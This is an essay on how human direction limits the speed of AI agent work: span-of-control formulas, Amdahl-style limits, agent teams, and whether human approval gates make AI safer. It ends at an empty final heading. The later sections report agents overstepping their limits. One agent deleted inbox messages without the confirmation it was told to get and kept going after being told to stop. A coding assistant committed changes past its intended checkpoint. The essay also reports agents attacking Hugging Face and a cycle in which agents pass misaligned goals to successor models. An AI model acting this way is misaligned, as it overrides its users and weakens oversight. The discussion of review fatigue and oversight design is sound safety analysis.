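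The specialist spends time on every question, including those they turn out not to be able to answer. Their span is therefore

span = 1 / (time per question × share of problems passed up)

Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and a specialist takes six minutes (0.1 hours) to answer a question. If workers pass 20% of their problems to the specialist, the span is 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50, because fifty workers produce ten questions an hour, which fill the specialist's time. If they pass on only 2%, the span is 500. Keeping the specialist busy only 70% of the time, so that the queue stays short, reduces these spans to 35 and 350.

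This is the fan-out formula from robotics without the "+ 1", and faster machines reduce the span in the same way. If each agent meets ten problems an hour instead of one, the span falls from 50 to 5. Someone who directs five fast agents may therefore handle as many questions as a manager with fifty human subordinates.

A firm can also reach 500 workers by adding a layer. The workers still pass up 20% of their problems, but to team leaders who can answer nine in ten of them. Each leader serves 50 workers, and only 2% of all problems reach the top, so one person there can serve ten leaders and their 500 workers. An extra layer has the same effect on the person at the top as better workers do, because both remove nine-tenths of the questions that person used to get.

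### Information technology and urgency

In Garicano's formula, technology can widen a span by making questions quicker to answer, as when a phone call replaces a walk across the factory, or by making them rarer, as a searchable manual does. The manual lets workers decide more themselves. Quicker answers can have the opposite effect, because a firm has less reason to train its workers when asking is easy. For example, if the time per question halves but workers pass 40% of problems to their manager instead of 20%, the span stays at 50 and the workers decide less than before.

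Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, judge that early empirical research has confirmed many of the theory's most important implications. That research supports the mechanism in human firms, but it doesn't provide values for AI agents, whose question times and error rates change with every model.

Several theories predict that firms become flatter when their work is more urgent. In the model in *Delay Cost, Knowledge Hierarchy, and Wages* (Chen and Suen, 2015), greater urgency leads employees at each level to solve harder problems themselves. The firm has fewer layers and wider spans, and most of the extra learning happens near the bottom. Patacconi's *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* also finds that urgency tends to widen spans, provided the firm gains a lot from specialisation. A question passed up two layers may wait in two queues, so a firm that needs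 a faster answer has to let the worker decide.

*The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* weighs managers' wages against the losses from slow decisions, and concludes that spans should be wider at lower levels, where the firm would need the most managers. As wages become less important relative to delay, the best spans at different levels become more alike. AI managers would be cheap compared with human ones, so a firm would have little reason to economise on them in the lower layers. It would instead need to economise on the attention of the people at the top.

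### AI in the knowledge economy

Ide and Talamàs add AI to a hierarchy like Garicano's in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023). Everyone in their model has the same amount of time and a level of knowledge between 0 and 1. Each firm has one solver and several workers, who bring the solver the problems they can't solve. Before AI arrives, the most knowledgeable solvers work with the most knowledgeable workers. This fits Garicano's formula, because more knowledgeable workers ask for less help, so the solver can support a larger team, and a larger team makes better use of a good solver.

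AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same level of knowledge, and each is a perfect substitute for a person at that level. Autonomous agents can be "co-workers", which take on problems themselves, or "co-pilots", which advise people. Non-autonomous agents can only advise. A person who leads co-workers receives the problems the agents can't solve, while a person with a co-pilot does the work and asks the machine for help with problems they can't solve.

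Garicano's reason for a hierarchy is that firms concentrate rare knowledge at the top because teaching it to every worker is expensive. AI agents with identical knowledge undermine that reason, since training a model on a rare problem teaches every copy. Ide and Talamàs's model also treats knowledge as a single scale, so anyone who knows more can solve everything that someone who knows less can. On those assumptions, better AI eventually leaves the person at the top with nothing to do, because a person who knows less than the agents could never answer a question they couldn't.

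*The Turing Valley* (2024) replaces the single scale of knowledge with two, and solving a problem requires enough of both kinds. The person may know more of one kind and the AI more of the other. Suppose the two kinds are coding and knowing what a clinic needs, and problems are spread evenly from easy (0) to hard (1) in each. An agent at 0.9 for coding and 0.5 for the clinic solves 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, of problems alone. A developer at 0.4 for coding and 0.9 for the clinic solves 36%. If each problem goes to whichever of them can solve it, they solve 61%. If they combine the agent's coding with the developer's knowledge of the clinic, they solve 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

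The last 20 points come from problems that neither could solve alone. The firm also gains because the agent screens out the problems it can solve by itself. *The Turing Valley* assumes that computing power is plentiful compared with people's time, so people's time limits how many such teams can form. The value of a person at the top therefore depends on knowing something the agents don't. The knowledge most likely to remain an advantage is knowing what the clinic, or the owner, wants.

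### More people at the top

If one person's attention is the limit, a firm can hire more people to give direction. In Liang's model, though, the best team shrinks from 100 people to 18 as agents improve. The model divides the human work among n people and adds the time they spend keeping in step:

completion time = cE/n + (β + γτ)n

E is the size of the task and c is the human effort per unit of it. The cost of agreeing with each colleague is β, τ is how much agents multiply each person's output, and γτ is the cost of fitting all that output together. The first part falls as the team grows and the second rises. Setting the slope to zero gives the fastest team:

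best team size = √(cE / (β + γτ))

For E = 5,000, Liang's chosen costs give:

| Agents | Effort per unit (c) | Coordination cost (β + γτ) | Best team | Completion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.7 | 60 | 84 |
| 5 times | 0.2 | 1.0 | 32 | 63 |
| 10 times | 0.1 | 1.5 | 18 | 55 |

In Liang's table, the best team shrinks mostly because there is less human work to share out. If the effort per unit fell to 0.1 and the coordination cost stayed at 0.5, the best team size would already be 32. Liang attributes the fall to the extra output that people have to integrate, but this accounts for the smaller part of it. Some of the rise in coordination cost is also built into the comparison, since Liang sets γ to zero for the team without AI and to 0.1 for all the others.

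Liang's claim that five people with the best agents can match fifty without them holds with these figures, with completion times of 107.5 and 125 respectively. But the formula assumes that everyone coordinates with everyone else. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, but in a hierarchy they have only 99 reporting lines, one for each person below the top. Firms use layers to avoid the pairwise coordination that slows Liang's large teams, and accept some of Williamson's fading in exchange. A firm with forty independent clinic websites can largely avoid both problems by giving each developer a few clinics to work on separately.

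### An AI manager in the middle

Making an AI system the manager is a cheaper way to add a layer. The system takes a goal from the developer, divides it among other agents, answers their questions and reports back. Because it can answer in seconds, it could manage hundreds of agents, so the organisation would need fewer layers than with human managers.

How much direction the developer gives up depends on what the AI manager does. Mookherjee separates three functions of managers, which are to process information, to supervise subordinates and to make decisions. An AI manager could do the first two and leave the decisions to her. Suppose its preparation cuts her time per question from six minutes to two. Alternatively, it could answer nine questions in ten itself. With each agent meeting one problem an hour and passing up 20%, the results are:

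| What the AI manager does | Agents she can direct | Her decisions per hour | Its decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Prepares questions for her | 150 | 30 | 0 |
| Answers nine in ten | 500 | 10 | 90 |
| Both | 1,500 | 30 | 270 |

When the AI manager only prepares the choices that agents refer upward, the human manager can have three times as many agents under her, and she still makes all of those choices herself. When the AI manager also answers some of them, she can have ten times as many agents without making any more decisions. The agents get more direction in total, but most of it no longer comes from a person. A firm that counted only the agents under her would wrongly credit her with the whole gain.

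Firms do the same with human managers, and it often works. The comparison is weaker for agents partly because a human subordinate has lived in the same world as the manager. A receptionist who hears "make booking easy for older patients" knows that some have shaky hands and that a few will phone no matter what the website offers. An AI model was trained on text about all this but may not apply it to the instruction, and it may lack information about this particular clinic's habits.

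Human managers also answer for their decisions. They can lose their bonus or their job, and Calvo and Wellisz's result depends on such a penalty. If an AI manager approves a change that exposes patients' records, the clinic will hold the developer or her firm responsible, even though she was never asked about the change.

Human supervisors may side with the people they supervise. Mookherjee describes Jean Tirole's model, in which a worker can bribe a supervisor to hide evidence from the owner, though the supervisor can't invent evidence. The owner has to reward the supervisor for reporting evidence the worker wants hidden, and reduce what the worker gains by concealment. An AI manager built on the same AI model as its agents could miss their faults without any bribe because it has the same blind spots, so rewarding it for reporting them would not help. A different model, or a person who checks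 a sample of the work, has a better chance of finding the faults.

The most serious difference is that an agent may give a confident wrong answer to a problem it should have passed on. Garicano's workers know when they can't solve a problem, so every unsolved problem goes up. Suppose agents make this mistake on 1% of problems. When the developer directs 50 agents, she decides ten questions an hour and misses one wrong answer every two hours. When she directs 500 through an AI manager that doesn't catch these errors, her workload is still ten questions an hour, but she misses five wrong answers an hour.

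At that scale, the developer directs mainly by choosing the goal and deciding what counts as an exception. This resembles what top executives do. The business historian Alfred Chandler, whom Mookherjee quotes, observed that executives often manage other executives instead of supervising the workforce. They also set budgets and replace managers who perform badly. The developer can likewise replace an AI manager, or stop a project, without knowing most of the choices the AI made.

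She can keep more of the direction for herself by reserving certain decisions, but under Garicano's formula this reduces the number of agents she can direct. If she reserves every decision involving patients' records, and such cases make up another 1% of problems, the share that reaches her rises from 2% to 3%. At six minutes per question, she can then direct 333 agents instead of 500.

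## If people were taken out of the loop, how much faster would the work go?

Once agents direct themselves, the other slow parts of a project still limit the speed-up. Say direction takes 4 of the booking page's 40 hours, and tests and a gradual release that agents can't speed up take another 4. With a developer directing the work, it can go at most 5 times as fast (40/8). Without the developer, the limit rises to 10 times (40/4).

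Let x be the share of the original time that neither people nor faster agents can shorten. Then

speed-up with people = 1 / (h + x + (1 − h − x)/s)

speed-up without people = 1 / (x + (1 − x)/s)

| Speed of the agent | Speed-up with the developer | Speed-up without her | Gain from removing her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 3.6 | 5.3 | 1.5 times |
| 100 times faster | 4.8 | 9.2 | 1.9 times |
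| Infinitely fast | 5 | 10 | 2 times |

Taking people out of the loop can make a project at most 1 + h/x times faster, where h is the share of time taken by human direction and x is the share taken by the other slow parts. If direction takes 10% of the time, the project could run up to 11 times faster when the other slow parts take 1%, but only 1.25 times faster when they take 40%.

These figures assume that the agent chooses as well as she would. If it misjudges what the clinic wants and has to build the page twice, the tests and the release also have to be done twice. The two rounds take 8 hours even if the coding takes no time, so the clinic gets its page no sooner than it would have with her.

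Removing people also removes the hours when they are busy elsewhere, which can make the gain look larger than it is. The transport analyst could have cut her review from 7.75 hours to 3.25 by answering each question immediately. Removing her would have saved only another 1.75 hours.

### Experiments, chips and customers

In laboratory science, x is large. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists ethics approval for work on people and animals, biosafety approval, and legal agreements between universities over data and materials, all of which take many months. Peer review can add years. Suppose a study takes 24 months, with 8 for experiments, 6 for approvals, 2 for direction and 8 for analysis and writing. An infinitely fast agent eliminates the time for analysis and writing, which leaves 16 months. If it also takes over the direction, the study still takes 14 months, a further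 speed-up of only 14%. The people on an ethics board don't direct the project, so the laboratory would still need their approval if its agents chose the experiments.

Most AI experiments don't need an ethics board's approval, but they do need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its products. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A company that replaced a hundred researchers with ten thousand agents would still have the same number of chips, and would need some of them to run the agents. Better agents might need fewer experiments because they chose more informative ones. How far better choices can make up for a lack of chips is unknown, and the one attempt to measure this that Cunningham and colleagues cite was inconclusive.

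Customers may be slower still. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, notes that factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, and that fewer than one in five American business establishments used AI. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. There may also be too little demand for what agents do best. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* gives the example of mathematical consulting, which the world wants too little of for any country to live by selling it. Slow uptake doesn't delay the building of the booking page, but it does delay patients' use of it, so a firm that measures speed by results will see a smaller speed-up.

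### Teams of agents

Agents that work together can also delay one another. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether Amdahl's law applies to teams of agents. They gave teams of one to five agents three kinds of programming job: writing a library of mathematical functions, analysing simulated data and drawing a picture in code. Each job had twenty subtasks, each with its own test, arranged in one of three ways. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

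| Arrangement of the twenty subtasks | Share treated as parallel | Amdahl's limit for five agents |
|---|---|---|
| 18 independent | 90% | 3.6 |
| 10 independent, 10 in a chain | 50% | 1.7 |
| 16 that depend on one another | 20% | 1.2 |

In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance. Teams gained most on the parallel jobs and almost nothing on the serial ones, as the law predicts. Even on the parallel jobs, the typical speed-up was about 2.2, significantly below the limit, though the shortfall was not significant for teams of Claude agents.

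Agents could work faster in these tests than Amdahl's formula predicts, because the formula leaves out the overlap between chained and independent subtasks. For two agents and the half-and-half arrangement, it gives a speed-up of 1.33. But if one agent worked through the chain while the other did the ten independent subtasks, they would finish in half the time, reaching the final limit of 2.

In the second experiment the agents divided up the work themselves. The median speed-up fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent. Agents overwrote each other's files and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Larger teams sent more messages and used more computing power without getting faster. The one advantage of self-organised teams was that a quick agent could take over work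 from a slow one.

Assigning the subtasks is a small piece of direction, but the teams without it lost about a third of their speed. However, nobody counted the time the researchers spent on the assignments, and a lead agent might have made them just as well. Newer models may also coordinate better. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. In the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents formed teams and divided up the work without being told to. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) likewise argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that the economic effects of AI depend on thresholds in how well agents coordinate, as well as on each agent's skill.

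### Do more agents solve harder problems?

In October 2026 Naam argued that large numbers of agents add much less than forecasts of runaway AI progress assume. He accepts that more agents can finish many problems sooner, but doubts that they can solve much harder ones, which he thinks AI research will require them to do.

His argument depends on how steeply returns diminish. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. If it grows as the 0.1 power of that number, doubling output takes 1,024 times as many. He contrasts such figures with a model by Alan Chan and colleagues, in which doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

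Repeated attempts at one problem show how returns can fall so quickly. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of solving it. A hundred independent attempts succeed 63% of the time and five hundred succeed 99% of the time, so the next ten thousand agents add almost nothing. If each agent's chance is one in a million, ten thousand attempts succeed only 1% of the time. Extra agents help a great deal with problems just out of one agent's reach, but hardly at all with problems that are much easier or much harder. Copies of one model do worse than this because they tend to fail in the same way.

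Naam's most striking figure comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. That fits the 0.1 power almost exactly. But token use doesn't measure the number of agents, and experiments also need chips. If OpenAI had only 1.6 times as many chips per researcher for experiments, even a thousandfold rise in tokens might not have produced more experiments. The figure is good evidence that something other than the agents' labour limited the work, but much weaker evidence about what agents could do with enough chips.

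Agents that divide a problem among themselves may also do better than agents that repeat the same attempt. OpenAI announced in September that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That is roughly a hundred years of work for one agent. But nobody can tell how much the last 9,000 agents contributed without also running 100 or 1,000 agents on the same problem.

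More such results have followed. *AI #196*, a November 2026 newsletter by thezvi, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. Naam had written that it was hard to see even a billion copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, that doubt already looks too strong. But the newsletter doesn't say whether the result came from many agents or from a better model, so Naam may still be right to doubt that running more copies of the same model would be enough.

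*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect a limit on the speed-up. Doubling the number of factories doubles the output of robots, but a second research team adds little if it discovers the same thing as the first. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different parts of a problem at the same time and combine the results. However many engineers join a robot factory today, its productivity won't double in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

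Better tools raise the ceiling, as an accurate simulator of the factory would by letting engineers test many changes at once. Trammell expects research to accelerate without limit if such tools improve as fast as the number of automated researchers grows. If they improve more slowly, he expects slower acceleration, and if they improve too slowly, he expects research to settle at a faster but steady rate. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring how much each group achieves, which would test Naam's claim directly.

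### Weak links

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole industries. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled an economy in which machines take over more and more tasks but every task remains necessary. In their model, growth depends mostly on the tasks that improve least. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a case against runaway AI cites their work to support the point that any one component of computing, such as storage or search, could hold back all the others.

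As with the booking page, once the agent is 100 times as fast as the developer, coding takes up so little of the total time that speeding it up further hardly matters.

Spending, like time, shifts toward work that still takes human hours. When machines make some services very cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on others, such as health care and education. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Each further speed-up in coding then raises the economy's average productivity by less, because coding makes up a shrinking share of what people buy.

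According to Faster, Please!, Charles Jones compares an economy with weak links to a set of pipes in which the narrowest one determines the flow. Some fields will have tighter bottlenecks than others. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) shows that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Taking people out of the loop raises the share of tasks AI performs but doesn't relieve the bottlenecks that remain.

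### When AI speeds up its own improvement

In AI research, unlike with the booking page, faster work produces better agents, which speed up the next round. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this loop must be for the work to keep accelerating without more people or more chips.

They measure progress on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If a new model scores one point higher and makes research 15% more productive, they estimate that algorithms become an extra 15% more efficient, which adds about another point. The loop can therefore sustain itself if each point raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, so one point leads to about 0.6 of a point, then about a third of a point, and the effect dies away.

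The 9% per point comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive, after a period in which its models had gained 16 points. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. If that were the true gain over the same 16 points, the figure would be 2 to 4% per point, and the loop would need to be roughly four to seven times as strong to reach the threshold. Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* gives a similar estimate of the shortfall, five to ten times.

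All these figures describe research that people still direct, so they don't show how strong the feedback loop would be without human direction. If a shortage of human judgment is holding the research back, removing people could strengthen the loop a good deal. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that full automation could be enough for feedback to overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues reply that full automation doesn't guarantee this, because ideas may get harder to find and chips may run short. They also say that the loop has been getting stronger, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

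They expect progress to come in spurts if AI can improve only some of the algorithms. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computation. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to that process can never make the whole more than twice as efficient as it was originally. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computation instead of time.

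The feedback loop also can't remove the limit set by a project's slow parts unless better AI shortens them. It raises s, the speed of the agent, but the booking page can't be finished more than ten times faster while the tests and the release take 4 hours.

### Removing one bottleneck after another

The natural reply is that people will work on whatever is slowest, and when they have fixed it they will move on to the next thing. Suppose the 4 hours of waiting consist of 2 hours of tests, an hour and a half of gradual release and half an hour of showing the receptionists how the page works. With an infinitely fast agent, the limit rises as follows:

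| What no longer takes any time | Slow hours left | Limit on the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 5 |
| Coding and direction | 4 | 10 |
| Coding, direction and tests | 2 | 20 |
| Coding, direction, tests and release | 0.5 | 80 |

Each step raises the limit by at least as large a factor as the one before, even though the later steps remove fewer hours. Saving the 4 hours of direction doubles the limit, saving the 2 hours of tests doubles it again, and saving the hour and a half of release then quadruples it. Assuming that today's slow parts are permanent could therefore make a forecast far too low.

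But removing a bottleneck has slow steps of its own. Someone who wants to replace a physical experiment with a simulation first has to run enough physical experiments to know that the simulation is right. New chips need new factories. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026, and better AI would not obviously reduce that opposition. Some delays also have a purpose. A gradual release lets a firm find faults while they affect only a few patients, and removing that delay would expose all patients to them.

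## Does the human limit make AI safer?

Human direction, like a gradual release, may be worth the delay it causes if it gives people time to find faults before those faults do much harm. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more control people cede to an agent, the greater the risks to people.

The case that the human limit makes AI safer is strongest when an agent can't do anything consequential without a person's decision. If the developer takes 15 minutes over each decision, the agent can take at most 32 consequential steps in an eight-hour day, however fast it runs. A harmful plan with ten such steps would take at least two and a half hours, and she would have ten chances to notice it. Even if she had only a one-in-three chance of recognising each harmful step, independently of the others, the plan would get past her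 less than 2% of the time.

A limit on pace could matter most in AI development. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a cycle in which agents pass their misaligned goals to the more capable agents they build. If a person has to approve each new generation, the cycle can't run faster than people can make those decisions.

The argument holds only if the agent cannot act without approval, the developer understands what she approves, and the agent cannot do much harm between approvals.

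### Can the agent go ahead anyway?

Telling an agent to ask first doesn't guarantee that it will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) reports a similar lapse during the building of a grading system. The finished system requires a person to accept or override every grade the AI proposes. But the coding assistant that helped build it was only instructed to stop for checks, and it committed a series of changes before the intended checkpoint, though no single step looked like a breach. The remedy was a gate that the assistant could not pass by itself.

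People also turn off the checks that require their approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

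### What a longer queue does to review

Suppose the gate holds, but the agents produce four times as much work for the developer to approve. In this example 5% of items are flawed, and the catch rates are invented:

| | 60 reviews a day | 240 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review | 8 min | 2 min |
| Flawed items | 3 | 12 |
| Share of flaws she catches | 80% | 40% |
| Flaws she misses | 0.6 | 7.2 |

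Both workloads fill an eight-hour day. When she checks four times as many items, she misses twelve times as many flaws, because she also catches a smaller share of them.

She could keep spending 8 minutes on each item and still miss only 0.6 flaws a day, but the queue would grow by 180 items a day. If the firm released those 180 unread, 9.6 flaws would get through each day. Quick reviews are therefore better than none, but the human limit protects the clinic fully only if the firm lets work wait. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, reviewers at these companies face a choice between rubber-stamping the agents' work and handing the review to more agents, and neither option makes the work wait.

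### How well do people review agents?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. Recent experiments suggest that people approve many requests they should reject, and that fatigue is only part of the reason.

In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. At the testers' rate, she would approve all ten steps of the plan 23% of the time, even if every step were clearly dangerous and she judged each one independently.

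The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain that fall, but not why they missed five in six near the start. They may have been careless because none of their own files were at stake. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to make automatic review the default. The company reports that people blocked only six commands that the automatic reviewer allowed, so adding a person would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, clearly dangerous commands are probably the easiest for software to recognise, and a person might add more where the harm depends on local knowledge.

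Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action allowed those seven 40% of the time. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding the phone call, they allowed these actions about a third of the time. For instance, 35% let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

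Another group first wrote rules for what the assistant could do, and mostly chose "ask me". They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Setting rules may have made them feel protected. The comparison is rough, because their rules determined which actions they saw, and Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group. But it does not support the idea that fewer prompts alone will restore attention.

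Longer reviews don't solve the problem either if people check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers short tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks missed. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. For 79% of the defects they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

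Almost all of them had done more than the required check. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again could not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have. Tasks with a defect that people fixed took 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for the rest, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. In a second round, after seeing how their first solutions had done, people fixed 51% of the defects, up from 28%. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks could reveal the defect, and they interpreted the results better.

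*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 reviews and then steadily less so. When this reviewer was sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent only 64% of actions. The result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to real reviewers. Anthropic's testers did get worse as sessions went on, but they started out so unreliable that a lighter workload might have helped them much less.

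Even an attentive reviewer may lack the information she needs because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, it may not be in the action itself. An agent might ask to copy a clinic's appointment list into a folder, and an hour later ask to share that folder with a contractor. Each request could be reasonable alone, but together they expose patients' records. So ten approvals don't give a reviewer ten independent chances to catch a harmful plan.

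### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared for the rare case the machine can't handle. A developer who stops writing code may slowly lose the skill to judge code.

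They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. A tired person approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training may favour such summaries, which make the next review even shallower. They present this as a risk and don't show it happening in a real system.

The evidence that using agents erodes people's ability to oversee them is also mixed. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people with more experience of agents were no worse at fixing hidden defects, though the sample was small and a loss of skill might take years to show. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, so if using agents erodes programming skill, oversight will probably suffer.

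The paper proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, regularly do some of the work unaided, and take breaks. It also proposes separating reviewers from anyone who benefits from an approval. Another proposal is to plant known errors, much as Anthropic did in its test. If a firm added three flawed items to the developer's 60 each day, she would spend 24 minutes a day reviewing them. After 20 working days, the firm would know her catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

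Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. They agree that better tools are necessary but doubt that explanations alone will help tired people.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to the position paper, but Anthropic's announcement from the same month amounts to a rival proposal. Both start from the observation that people approve requests by reflex. Anthropic's answer is to have software review individual commands, while the paper recommends supporting the human reviewer. The two are partly compatible, since the paper also recommends automatic checks wherever no judgement is needed.

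### Harm between decisions

Requiring a person's approval limits how often an agent gets permission, but the agent may do a lot with each permission. An agent that wrongly deletes one record a second will delete 900 in the 15 minutes before the developer's next decision, and an agent a hundred times as fast will delete 90,000. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test run, between two human decisions. Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that small mistakes can cascade because agents work fast and across many systems at once.

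Raising the limit on output therefore tends to weaken the limit on harm. If an agent building the booking page checks in four times instead of sixteen, each approval covers four times as much work.

A firm can limit what the agent can do instead of reviewing its work more often. It can give the agent a copy of the website to work on, access to one clinic's records instead of forty, and a maximum of ten deletions an hour. These limits hold even if the developer approves every request without reading it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends such restrictions because they let people save their attention for the decisions that could have the greatest impact.

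### Slow work towards a bad goal

Suppose a clinic wants fewer missed appointments, and a developer uses an AI agent to change its booking system. The agent proposes a deposit for each booking, then a charge for late cancellations, then a ban on anyone who has missed two visits. The developer reads each proposal carefully before approving it, and each change does exactly what the agent said it would. Six months later, fewer patients miss appointments because the poorest have stopped booking them. Her reviews slowed the changes, but the extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to check which patients had stopped coming.

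A limit on pace is therefore different from control over direction. It also offers no protection if the person giving approval wants something harmful.

Conversely, a firm can keep control of its goals with little delay. It can set them carefully, let agents work quickly, and check the results each month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this being "over the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where a person approves each decision. Being over the loop suits large volumes of work, but the overseer sees harm to individuals late. The clinic might want a person to approve every ban on a patient and to check only monthly figures for everything else.

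People may also pay more attention to direction than to individual steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests for permission. But users probably reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a change of mind. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a detail the plan leaves out.

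### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* says that their design must let people oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

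- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- reject, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

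These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, amendments published in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to understand and override the system, so a signature alone isn't enough. But it sets no minimum time per decision or maximum number of decisions a day. Except for biometric matches, it doesn't require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. So a firm could train its reviewer, warn her about automation bias, give her a stop button, and still send her 240 cases a day.

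The supplier of an AI system must enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, but the organisation that uses the system decides how many cases each reviewer gets. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call this division of responsibility asymmetric. Whether the law keeps reviewers attentive will depend largely on how regulators test for attention. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that a reviewer has a stop button, and a trial with planted errors would show whether she notices when to press it.

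### What waiting costs

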